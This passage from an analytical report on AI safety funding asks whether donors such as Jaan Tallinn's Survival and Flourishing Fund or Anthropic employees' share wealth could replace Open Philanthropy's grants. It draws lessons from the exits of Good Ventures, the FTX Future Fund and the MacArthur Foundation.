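The Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted the pledges to bring in more donors and make its grantees more independent, and over several years they may well do so. But in an emergency, a matching pledge pays less as other donors leave, when a backup donor should give more. If FAR AI's other donors had all left, it would have lost the pledge too and kept only $200,000 of the $919,000. Where a grant from Open Philanthropy counted as outside money, a group that lost the grant could also have lost some of Tallinn's money.

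An investigator estimating how much SFF would have paid without Open Philanthropy should therefore treat conditional money separately. About $24.6 million of the 2025 round was unconditional.

### Which groups would Tallinn have been likely to fund?

Tallinn's interests overlap with Open Philanthropy's but are broader and more unusual. Habryka describes Tallinn's giving as "very intellectually diverse", with most of it aimed at aligning, controlling or otherwise shaping superintelligent AI. The rest has included longevity research and a campaign to give rivers legal rights. For 2026, SFF planned separate rounds of $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

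Within AI safety, SFF funds many small and unusual projects. The median recommendation in 2025 was about $240,000. Three researchers, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor, each got between $200,000 and $260,000 for work they lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, got $1.6 million, most of it as a matching pledge. SFF also supported policy groups that differ widely in politics and methods, including the AI Policy Institute ($1.6 million) and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation ($777,000).

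A small theory group, or a policy group that wanted distance from Good Ventures, was therefore a good candidate for Tallinn's money, while a large lab with high computing costs or a training program that paid stipends to hundreds of people was a poor one. SFF's conditions could also rule a group out. Individual researchers need a charity to host them, and recipients normally have to release their work as open source, although SFF makes exceptions where openness would defeat the purpose.

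Some of SFF's 88 recommendations went to groups that Open Philanthropy also funded, such as MATS. But three other groups that relied on Open Philanthropy's money, Redwood Research, BlueDot Impact and the Horizon Institute, aren't in the 2025 table. They may not have applied, or recommenders may have thought they had enough money. The recommendations that don't overlap with Open Philanthropy's grants aren't a good guide to where Tallinn could do without it, because even a full count of shared grantees would miss groups that he would have funded only if Open Philanthropy had stopped.

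Open Philanthropy often didn't want to fund the groups that Tallinn was keenest to support. Lightcone Infrastructure got $1.3 million in 2025, although by Habryka's account Open Philanthropy had refused to fund any of its projects except LessWrong. Such grants show that a group could survive without Open Philanthropy's money. They are weaker evidence about the groups that Open Philanthropy did support, because those groups had larger budgets and more conventional plans, and Tallinn's recommenders may have found them less exciting.

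### Splitting the bill

Habryka's organization launched a platform called Lightcone Commons in 2026 to try to ease the giver's dilemma, in which each of two willing donors would rather the other paid. Business investors, by contrast, want to be first because early money buys the most equity.

Each funder on the platform ranks what it wants to fund, sets a maximum amount for each item, and can delegate some or all of these decisions to evaluators. When several funders want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. For example, if one funder has $10 million to give, another has $5 million, and both want a project to receive $300,000 in total, the first pays $200,000 and the second pays $100,000.

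If either funder leaves, the other can pay the full $300,000 by giving up whatever ranks lowest on its own list. The larger funder would have to give up $100,000 and the smaller one $200,000. The project still gets its money as long as it ranks high enough on the remaining funder's list, so in that case neither funder is necessary, even though the larger one paid two-thirds of the cost.

That changes if the funders are willing to pay different amounts. Suppose the smaller one would pay for only the first $150,000. The two then split that part, $100,000 to $50,000, and the larger one pays the other $150,000 alone. The project still gets $300,000 if the smaller funder leaves, but if the larger one leaves, it gets only $150,000 and may not be able to start.

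The software stores each funder's list, so it can recalculate every grant with one funder removed. These projects therefore have a partial record of what another donor would have paid, which is very unusual in philanthropy.

However, the calculation assumes that nobody else reacts, and the first round shows why they might. Habryka's tentative list of funders included about $5 million from Moskovitz and $10 million that Tallinn would give only if others gave $10 million. The other contributions added up to roughly $9.3 million, though some of those amounts were minimums. If Moskovitz had withdrawn and nobody had given more, the remaining funders could have fallen just short of Tallinn's condition, and the round could have lost his $10 million as well as Moskovitz's $5 million.

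## Could money earned at AI companies have paid instead?

Tallinn could have rescued some of Open Philanthropy's grantees, but never most of them at once. People who have grown rich at AI companies might eventually be able to support that many. *Lab-derived wealth* is philanthropic money that comes from shares in, or pay from, AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. By late 2026 the promised amounts were very large, but there was little evidence that the money had reached AI safety groups, and almost none of it existed when most of those groups started.

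### How much money is there?

Most of this money is Anthropic stock. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the plans for giving away some of the company's shares. The table values those shares at $87.64 each, the closing price on November 23.

| Shares | Value | Status in late November 2026 |
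|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledges | $118 billion | Promised, but not legally binding |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Set aside, with no timetable for spending |
| Anthropic's match for employees' gifts | $49 billion | Promised by the company |
| Employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Pledged, but mostly locked until spring 2027 |

The last two rows scale down estimates by the news site TechCrunch, which used a price of about $95.

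Each Anthropic founder holds about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money or when. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same pledges at $37.8 billion, based on Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. Their value has since tripled without anyone pledging more, and it could fall just as quickly.

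The Public Benefit Fund is more certain, since Anthropic has already put 5% of its shares into it, but its purpose is vague. It is a company that Anthropic owns, not a charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It mentions AI safety research only as work that Anthropic does internally, so it would be a mistake to count the $74 billion as AI safety money.

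The employees' shares are more promising. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. The company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees, and one for each given by newer employees. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that Anthropic recorded a non-cash expense for charity in the figures it showed investors before the sale. The company's contributions therefore look more reliable than the founders' pledges, which cost the company nothing.

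The OpenAI Foundation is the other big source. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. It planned to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and Manifund guesses that $250 million of that would go to AI safety. By the summer the foundation had announced $130 million in grants of all kinds. Manifund counts two people working on the foundation's AI safety grants, compared with 70 at Coefficient. To give away $250 million in a year, the foundation's two staff would each have to handle $125 million, almost nine times as much as each of Coefficient's staff, so the money could easily arrive late.

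### What has reached AI safety groups?

The largest documented payment went to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). That is more than Tallinn put into SFF's main round in 2026, but Anthropic chose the recipient, and a research lab that had lost its main donor would have got nothing.

Anthropic has committed ten times as much to other causes. It has promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career people in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. These may be good uses of the money, but they don't replace an AI safety grant.

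In February, before the public sale, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares to investors. TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that they sold less than the buyers wanted. The company's valuation roughly quadrupled by November, so waiting paid off. A donor who planned to give the shares away could defend waiting for the same reason, but a charity that needed the money in April couldn't use the gain.

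Some money earned at AI companies has probably reached nonprofits through advisers. Longview Philanthropy, which helps rich people choose grants, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and Manifund expects about $350 million in 2026. Part of that increase may come from AI company staff. Manifund's totals don't separate donors by where they made their money, so the known payments are a minimum.

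A small part of the promised money would be enough to change the field. Employees' shares and the company match come to about $70 billion. If the donors spent a tenth of that on AI safety over ten years, they would give $700 million a year, or 70% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. It is hard to predict whether they will. They may prefer to fund malaria nets or animal welfare, and those who move shares into donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that hold money until the donor picks a recipient) have no deadline for giving the money away.

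### Why the dates matter

Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for about six years when Anthropic was founded in 2021. When BlueDot started in 2022, Anthropic's staff were still years away from a public market for their shares. The OpenAI Foundation took its present form only in 2025. We can therefore learn almost nothing from wealth earned at AI companies about whether groups as old as BlueDot depended on one funder to get started.

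Salaries are a partial exception, because AI researchers were well paid long before they could sell shares. Several people now at Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have publicly pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Five people who each earned $500,000 and gave a tenth could together have given $250,000, the size of Open Philanthropy's first grant to MATS, though this doesn't show that any of them would have. A $5 million lab budget was far more than they could have given.

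Money earned at AI companies matters much more for continuing dependence, though even there the answer can depend on a few months. Most Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days after the November 18 prospectus, or until about May 17, 2027, although the restriction could end sooner depending on when the company reports its results. Suppose a nonprofit lab loses its Coefficient grant at the end of December 2026. With four months of reserves, it runs out of money at the end of April and closes. With nine months, it lasts until the end of September, which gives a sympathetic employee the summer to release the shares, choose the lab and send enough money to keep it open.

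Some of the founders' shares could become available around the same time as the employees', but the rest may stay locked until November 2027. Big donors also tend to start slowly. Kumar Garg, who runs an organization that matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

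Money can affect other donors before it arrives. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that donations had become more valuable because Anthropic money was coming. He reasoned that groups need to survive to use the later money at all, and that those that grow now will be able to use it well. Coefficient reasoned similarly about global health in July, when it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. Its announcement cited, in Pollard's words, "considerably more future funding for this kind of work".

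If Coefficient is spending faster in AI safety for the same reason, it is making some of its current grants because it expects new wealth that might later replace them. An investigator might ask whether Anthropic's staff would cover a grantee's 2026 budget in 2028, but that budget would already be larger partly because Coefficient expected those staff to become donors.

Whether an organization would exist without Open Philanthropy also depends on the year in question. Without Open Philanthropy, a training program it helped start in 2021 might have started in 2027 with an Anthropic employee's money. In that case, the program would not have existed in 2026 without Open Philanthropy, but it would have by 2028.

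### Several donors, one share price

Backup donors are most useful if they don't all run out of money together. Suppose each of two backups has a 20% chance of being unable to pay in a given year. If their troubles are unrelated, there is a 4% chance that neither can pay. If the same stock market crash would ruin both, that chance is 20%, and the second backup adds no protection.

Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for the company's first backers, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). A fortune of $1 billion would cover Tallinn's contribution to SFF's 2025 round 29 times over, but only one year of Coefficient's expected AI safety giving.

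Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it, a spokesman told the New York Times. The article, quoted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), puts the stake's value in the billions. The spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether the money is meant for AI safety or how much say the couple have over it. If they do control it, it isn't a substitute for Moskovitz's giving, because without him as a donor this money would be missing too.

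Other funders are also linked to Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Besides Moskovitz, the investors included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. Coefficient, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt's science foundation account for more than 60% of the AI safety giving that Manifund expects for 2026. Not all of this money depends on Anthropic, since Moskovitz's main fortune came from Facebook and some of these investors may have sold their shares. But The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* also describes the movement's biggest donors as holders of AI-linked stock, and a general fall in AI shares would hurt the OpenAI Foundation as well.

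Anthropic's share price moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading. Each $1 fall takes about $3 billion off the four pools in the table, three times what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in a year. But even a 90% crash would leave about $26 billion. Up to a point, a crash would be a bigger threat to the donors' willingness to give than to their ability to give. Someone whose shares have lost most of their value may decide to keep the rest, and the founders have no obligation to give.

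Donors who follow the same advice can also all stop funding a group at once. Pollard thinks Coefficient is well placed to handle the new donors' money, although Berger said in July, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role." Anthropic employees who let Coefficient's staff choose their grants could replace Good Ventures if it stopped paying, but their money would not help a group that the staff had lost confidence in.

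Transformer expects little Anthropic money to reach groups that oppose the AI companies, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. It expects much more to go to groups that test models, do alignment research or write rules that companies can accept. Coefficient already supports many groups of that kind, so the new money may give them a second donor but do little for the companies' critics.

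### Groups that can't accept the money

Some organizations restrict the money they accept from AI companies because they assess or report on those companies. METR, which tests whether AI models are dangerous, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". That policy rules out money from the Public Benefit Fund and Amodei's pledge. It seems to allow donations from ordinary engineers at those companies, but METR added that in practice it has been much stricter and has turned donations down.

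The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, has a written policy that goes further. It refuses contributions from organizations directly involved in developing and deploying frontier AI, and it doesn't currently accept personal donations from their employees either. If Coefficient, Transformer's main funder, withdrew, Transformer could not turn to the largest new pool of money in the field unless Tarbell changed this policy.

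Neither policy, as stated, specifies how to treat investors. Tallinn and Moskovitz are not employees or executives of Anthropic, but both have had a large financial interest in it. A rule against all money derived from AI shares might exclude several of the field's main funders, so a group that adopted it would need an unusually broad set of other donors. Pooled funds raise the same difficulty if they mix employees' gifts with other people's.

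Other groups have fewer restrictions. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer checked, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had not published a conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from the companies' staff. Such groups could replace a lost grant more easily, but might lose credibility by doing so. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become major donors to nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

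A testing group that replaced Coefficient's money with gifts from Anthropic's staff might therefore survive but lose its standing as an independent reviewer. Someone who values the group because it checks Anthropic would value those gifts at much less than their cash amount.

### Did Open Philanthropy help create its own substitutes?

Anthropic's staff might not have become donors without Open Philanthropy, so we can't assume that they could have replaced it. Open Philanthropy's grants helped build a community of people worried about advanced AI, and some of those people went to work at AI companies, became rich and now want to fund AI safety. If we imagine the years since 2015 without Open Philanthropy, we may have to leave out some of these donors too.

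The strong version of this argument is that Anthropic itself would not exist without Moskovitz. He gave money to OpenAI early on, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and he invested in their company at the start and served as an observer on its board. But Amodei was approaching several investors in early 2021, and Tallinn was willing to lead the first round. It is hard to believe that the company would have failed without Moskovitz's share of that $124 million round. The strong version needs other support, such as evidence that Open Philanthropy's grants brought the founders or their first researchers into the field.

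A weaker version seems more likely to be right. Without Open Philanthropy, AI companies would still have made many people rich, but fewer of them would have wanted to pay for AI safety. Anthropic has many personal ties to Open Philanthropy and effective altruism. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a blog post in 2019 about becoming an effective altruist. Transformer found that early in 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

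The conference figures suggest that wealth from AI doesn't automatically produce donors with these interests, since the other four companies also pay very well. But the figures are weak evidence, because three of the 30 were recruiters, attending a conference doesn't show that someone donates, and Anthropic may have hired people who already held these views. The figures also don't separate Open Philanthropy's influence from that of effective altruism, which had other founders and funders.

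Some direct evidence suggests that the interest in charity came before Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which causes could do the most good. Pollard describes this as the start of their friendship. The conversation took place years before Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, so its grants can't explain why these two cared about giving effectively. The grants might still explain why AI safety charities existed for them to support, or why many of the company's later employees had heard of AI safety. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from effective altruism, which makes it harder to guess where their own money will go.

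Suppose, using invented numbers, that lab donors would have a 60% chance of replacing a particular grant if Coefficient stopped paying in 2028. If Open Philanthropy had instead been absent from 2015 onward, replacement would also depend on whether a company like Anthropic would still have made its staff rich (say an 80% chance) and whether those staff would then have cared about AI safety charities (say 50%). The chance of replacement would fall to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 24%. The 50% estimate accounts for most of the drop and has the least evidence behind it.

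None of this affects a group preparing to lose its Coefficient grant next year. Anthropic's employees already own their shares and can pay the group's salaries whether or not Open Philanthropy helped bring those employees into the field.

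## What happens when a large donor leaves a whole field?

Joint removal has happened a few times, when a large donor left a field and all its grantees there had to look for new money at once. Good Ventures left several small areas in 2024. The FTX Future Fund, a large funder of AI safety, collapsed in 2022. Outside AI, the MacArthur Foundation, a large American private foundation, stopped funding work to reduce nuclear risk.

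### Good Ventures leaves several small areas

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes". They made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it had already told the grantees who were immediately affected. It didn't publish a list, and Berger's announcement for Open Philanthropy named only research on the moral standing of digital minds. Readers worked out much of the rest in the comments, including wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects, and groups that build the rationality community, a movement interested in clear thinking that formed around LessWrong. One reader asked how other donors were supposed to step in without knowing what Good Ventures had dropped.

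Good Ventures said that each new cause took up its leaders' time and energy, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. The commenter whom others addressed as Moskovitz wasn't convinced that helping insects was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and wanted someone who felt strongly about insects to take over. Good Ventures had first tried to reject individual grants for work the commenter disagreed with, but it was too hard to tell beforehand which ones would turn out badly. It therefore dropped whole categories, so a group couldn't keep its funding by doing better work than others in its category.

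The farm animal welfare budget stayed the same, and the money went to other work within that program. Anyone who looked only at Good Ventures' total giving to farm animals would not have noticed that it had stopped funding any area.

The best-documented case is Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of wild animals and funds academics who do the same. Open Philanthropy supplied about half of its budget of roughly $4 million a year. According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, written by someone at the organization a few months after Open Philanthropy left the field, the funder's grant of $2 million a year ran until June 30, 2026. Wild Animal Initiative had two years to prepare only because Open Philanthropy had already made a long grant.

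Within months, it also had a replacement donor. The Navigation Fund, a new foundation backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, said it would maintain funding through 2026 for all the regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal program had to drop. Wild Animal Initiative would get about $1 million, enough to replace Open Philanthropy's money for the second half of 2026. A wild animal program at New York University, whose Open Philanthropy money would run out in August 2025, could expect about $200,000 a year. Habryka had predicted that dropping unusual causes would make donors like McCaleb less likely to give, but this exit led McCaleb's foundation to give more, at least for a while.

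The Navigation Fund pledged to replace all of this money until the end of 2026, but Wild Animal Initiative still expected to cut its budget by about 40%, to $2.4 million. The pledge wasn't binding, and the fund would decide only in late 2026 whether to pay for 2027. Wild Animal Initiative thought a grant for 2027 was more likely than not and a grant for 2028 less likely than not. It wanted to be able to cover all its costs without either donor by the end of 2027.

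Wild Animal Initiative planned to keep most or all of its staff and to cut its grants to academic researchers by 50–80%. Someone who checked in 2027 whether the organization still existed would miss most of this loss, because it would fall on university scientists, many of whom may never have dealt with Open Philanthropy.

The field also lost expected growth, which replacing Open Philanthropy's existing grants would not restore. Open Philanthropy had been giving more to wild animal welfare since its first grant in 2019, and people in the field hoped it would help start new projects, such as a field trial of wildlife contraception. The only other funder Wild Animal Initiative knew of that could give $3 million or more a year and had some interest in its approach was the Navigation Fund, which planned no further grants in the area until at least 2027.

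Rethink Priorities, a research organization that studies neglected causes, did less well. Good Ventures had supported much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals, including publications on shrimp and farmed insects. The Navigation Fund promised to keep the insect research going through 2026, but other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. Some of that gap may predate the exit, because Rethink's wild animal program had not been getting Open Philanthropy money, according to Wild Animal Initiative's update. One person estimated, while calling the estimate speculative, that Rethink had also lost significant funding for research on digital minds. Rethink had raised some money to replace this, but nobody had made a long-term commitment.

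Outsiders can't easily count how many groups the Navigation Fund rescued. It didn't publish a list, apparently because at least one charity thought being named would hurt its reputation. A researcher who relied on public announcements would therefore underestimate how much of the money had been replaced.

Lightcone Infrastructure was the best-known group in the rationality community to lose support, and it later got money from SFF. Habryka thought the new policy was more like a blacklist than a choice of priorities. The commenter addressed as Moskovitz replied that broad rules had been necessary in practice.

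Good Ventures partly reversed its decision 16 months later, reopening to funding work on digital minds and right-of-center AI policy. For the time being, it would consider the policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-run future, only case by case. Berger's update of October 1, 2025, didn't mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationality community. Berger didn't think the reversal changed very much in practice, because Open Philanthropy was by then directing more money from other donors.

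The donor's exit in effect left a group working on digital minds with at least 16 months to fund from reserves or other donors.

### The FTX Future Fund collapses

Grantees of the Future Fund, which was financed by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had no time to prepare. According to Longterm Wiki's *FTX's 'Effective Altruism' Future Fund Team Resigns*, the fund's leaders all resigned on November 10, 2022, as FTX collapsed, and warned that the fund might not honor its grants and pledges. Groups that had already received their money might have to return it, because the creditors of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover its gifts.

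In this case Open Philanthropy was the substitute. It had no money in FTX, so the collapse left its funds intact, and it already had staff who knew the field. That same month it invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community of people concerned with the long-term future. But it warned in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* that applying did not guarantee funding and that staff would use the same standard as in its other programs.

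The standard for getting a grant was about to rise. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy explained that it would have many more proposals to choose from if FTX's money stopped, and would have to fund a smaller percentage of them. It might also make smaller grants, and some projects it would have funded before the collapse might get nothing.

Suppose that before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy could fund 50 of its 100 applicants, and FTX was funding 25 other groups of the same size and quality. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy has 125 applicants but can still fund only 50, or 40% of them. On average, it funds 10 of FTX's former groups and turns down 10 applicants it would otherwise have funded. The field loses 25 funded groups, including 10 that never had any money from FTX.

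This makes it difficult to measure how much of the lost funding other donors replaced by tracking which of the departed donor's grantees survive. In the example, none of the funding has been replaced, because Open Philanthropy's total giving hasn't changed, but 40% of the grantees survive, which could be mistaken for a 40% replacement rate. To find out whether other donors filled the gap, an investigator would have to know whether they gave more than they had planned to.

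Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for AI safety, or even a list of which groups Open Philanthropy, SFF or others rescued and which ones ended. Compiling one would mean matching the Future Fund's grants and promises with later grants by recipient, and allowing for projects that would have ended anyway. The total the fund had promised to AI safety groups would give the size of the gap, but not the number of groups that depended on the fund.

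The records do show that some of the help went to people instead of projects. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to support the career transitions of individuals who had lost Future Fund grants. Someone who used this money to find a new job may well have stayed in the field, but the original project probably ended. (Open Philanthropy listed its grants to organizations separately, so the $753,162 is only part of what it gave.)

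Smaller donors reacted fast. Nonlinear, an organization that supports AI safety projects, announced emergency funding on November 13, three days after the Future Fund's leaders resigned. Someone had set up a job-matching service by November 21. Such help can keep a researcher going for a few months but can't support a large organization for years. Funding was still short in 2023, when requests to Lightspeed Grants far exceeded the money it had.

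The rescue also makes it harder to say who depends on Open Philanthropy. Suppose a lab started with the Future Fund's money in 2022 and has relied on Open Philanthropy's since 2023. Open Philanthropy didn't found the lab, but the lab might have closed without its help. Another lab that found a new donor in 2022 and never took Open Philanthropy's money may also have benefited, because it would have faced many more competitors for funding if Open Philanthropy hadn't taken on some of FTX's grantees.

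### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation gave its grantees much more warning. According to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, it decided at the end of 2020 to stop its nuclear grantmaking. It planned to continue making grants until 2023. The foundation had funded work on international security since 1984. Between October 2014 and June 2020 it made 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organizations, according to an evaluation it commissioned, *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020).

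Estimates of MacArthur's share of the field's private funding range from about a third to almost half. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put it at around $15 million out of $47 million a year, or 32%. Toma headed a network of peace and security funders and had access to its data. One grantee recalled that MacArthur's own estimate was around 45%. The estimates may differ mostly because people average grants over time differently, since Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* gives around $20 million a year, which would be 43% of Toma's total.

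MacArthur said it left because it couldn't reach its goals in time. By 2025, it wanted to strengthen the system of treaties and norms that limits nuclear weapons, and by 2030, it wanted a global agreement to stop making the materials for them and eliminate existing stocks. Gienapp and colleagues found that grantees had produced good research and kept diplomatic channels open, but saw no sign that the system was becoming stable enough for the larger goals. They attributed much of this lack of progress to politics, including the Trump administration's hostility to earlier agreements. One grantee attributed MacArthur's exit to a new president taking over just as the foundation's lead nuclear program officer left, which meant nobody senior remained to argue for the program.

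The foundation spent about $30 million over the last three years. About $12.8 million of that was flexible support for ten "anchor" organizations that the rest of the field relied on. These grants were in effect *exit grants*, final grants that give a recipient time to find other income. The rest went mostly to bringing in new people, questioning the theory of nuclear deterrence, and studying the security risks of nuclear power. Many of the 88 earlier recipients therefore probably got no exit grant, though some may have had only a single short project.

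The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) drew on interviews with grantees, experts and other funders until July 2024. Nearly half of the ten anchor organizations had found "some form or amount of replacement funding", which could include a small grant that replaced only a tenth of MacArthur's money. Most of the ten were worried about whether they could carry on as before, and a couple thought their organization or the field was in crisis. Yet the evaluators gave this part of the program their highest rating, "good progress", partly because every organization had at least taken steps to raise money.

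Some grantees also told the evaluators that MacArthur had been fundamental to their existence. This could mean that they needed MacArthur to get started or to keep operating, but the evaluators didn't test either claim. The interviews ended within about a year of the last grants, when many groups may still have had money to spend, so it was too early to tell which would close.

### A replacement that disappeared

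In 2022, Longview Philanthropy had hired Carl Robichaud, an experienced nuclear grantmaker from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and expected to give about $10 million a year. Toma therefore predicted that the field would be short by only about $5 million a year after 2023 if other donors didn't change their plans.

The nuclear groups had lost their largest donor, and the main replacement was supposed to be $10 million from Longview, most of it from the FTX Future Fund. After FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed because of a fraud that had nothing to do with these groups, Longview had only about $500,000 to give to nuclear policy in 2023. That would make the gap about $14.5 million instead of $5 million. Open Philanthropy, which had raised its bar for grants and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity, didn't fill the gap either.

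Cirincione's *Acknowledging Failure* cites a figure from Toma's former network that puts foundation giving to the whole field at only $23 million by 2023, $24 million less than Toma's estimate for earlier years. Even if MacArthur had accounted for $20 million of the older total and nothing in 2023, other donors must have cut their giving by about $4 million. The comparison is rough because foundations often record a multi-year grant in the year they approve it, which can make the following years look worse for recipients than they were.

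Cirincione, a longtime arms control advocate, described a field "in a death spiral". Global Zero, one of its largest organizations, had collapsed, and Women's Action for New Directions, which had been active in the 1980s movement, had closed. In 2022 Toma had listed Global Zero among the groups that were taking risks and attracting new people. But Cirincione doesn't show that either group closed because MacArthur left. He also blames a lack of public support and the movement's failure to change policy, and Women's Action for New Directions closed before MacArthur's exit was complete.

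New money has since arrived, but late and through a consortium. Carnegie, Longview and two other funders started it in April 2025 with $10.2 million to spend over two years, as Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported. That is about $5 million a year, or a third of what MacArthur used to give by Toma's estimate. The field might have received some of this money anyway, since Carnegie was already one of its main funders.

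In January 2026, the consortium chose its first twelve projects from nearly 500 applications and awarded them a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the promising proposals alone totaled more than $68 million, so the consortium could fund about 8% of that amount. A second call for proposals followed in May.

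These grants do little to replace MacArthur's support for particular organizations. Inside Philanthropy named 14 recipients of MacArthur's final grants. Only one, the Council on Strategic Risks, leads a project on the consortium's list, and another, the Middlebury Institute, is a partner in a project. The consortium also pays for specific projects, while MacArthur gave its anchor organizations flexible money they could spend on rent and salaries. The field recovered some of its funding, but any organization that had closed in 2024 for lack of money couldn't apply for a grant in 2025.

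### Why did donors replace some of the money and not the rest?

| | Good Ventures | FTX Future Fund | MacArthur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | About half of Wild Animal Initiative's budget | A major share, but no reliable figure | 32–45% of private nuclear security funding |
| Time until the money stopped | 14 months to two years in the known cases | None | About three years |
| Reason | Leaders' limited time and conviction | Collapse of the donor's business | Goals out of reach, perhaps also new leadership |
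| Main substitute | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 | Open Philanthropy, for selected grantees | A consortium, from 2025 |

Notice helps grantees only if another willing donor exists or has time to emerge. MacArthur's nuclear grantees had the most notice, three years, along with about $30 million in final grants, but their field's funding still fell by about half. Wild Animal Initiative found a new donor long before its grant ran out. The nuclear groups seemed to have found one too, but that donor lost its money before MacArthur's grants ended.

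The size of the gap relative to other donors' resources explains more. The Navigation Fund needed only about $1.3 million to support the two wild animal groups through 2026. To replace MacArthur, the other nuclear funders would have had to raise their combined giving by nearly half, from $32 million to $47 million a year. If Coefficient had left AI safety in 2025, the other funders on Manifund's list would have had to give about 3.6 times as much as they did. The nuclear field still shrank badly, even though its gap was much smaller on this measure than AI safety's would have been.

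A donor's reason for leaving can also affect whether others step in. Other donors could learn nothing about the quality of FTX's grantees from its collapse. Good Ventures made a point of saying that it wasn't judging the work, and the commenter addressed as Moskovitz openly hoped that others would fund it. MacArthur also praised its grantees, but it left after an evaluation had found their ultimate goals out of reach. The evaluation came with a warning not to read it as a verdict on the whole field. Even so, when another group of donors consulted people about filling the gap, a minority of them suspected that MacArthur had good reasons to leave. Cirincione thinks donors doubt that groups like MacArthur's grantees can change nuclear policy at all.

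Three cases can't separate these explanations. MacArthur's exit combined a large gap, a discouraging reason, and the bad luck of Longview's backer failing. The evidence on the two smaller exits also comes mostly from organizations that survived long enough to describe them, so it probably makes replacement look more common than it was.

The most likely substitute for a donor can also change quickly. In October 2022, the Future Fund would have seemed one of the most likely funders to replace Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. Even a careful estimate of the probability of replacement made that month would have been badly out of date by mid-November.

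## What became of AI safety groups whose Open Philanthropy money ended?

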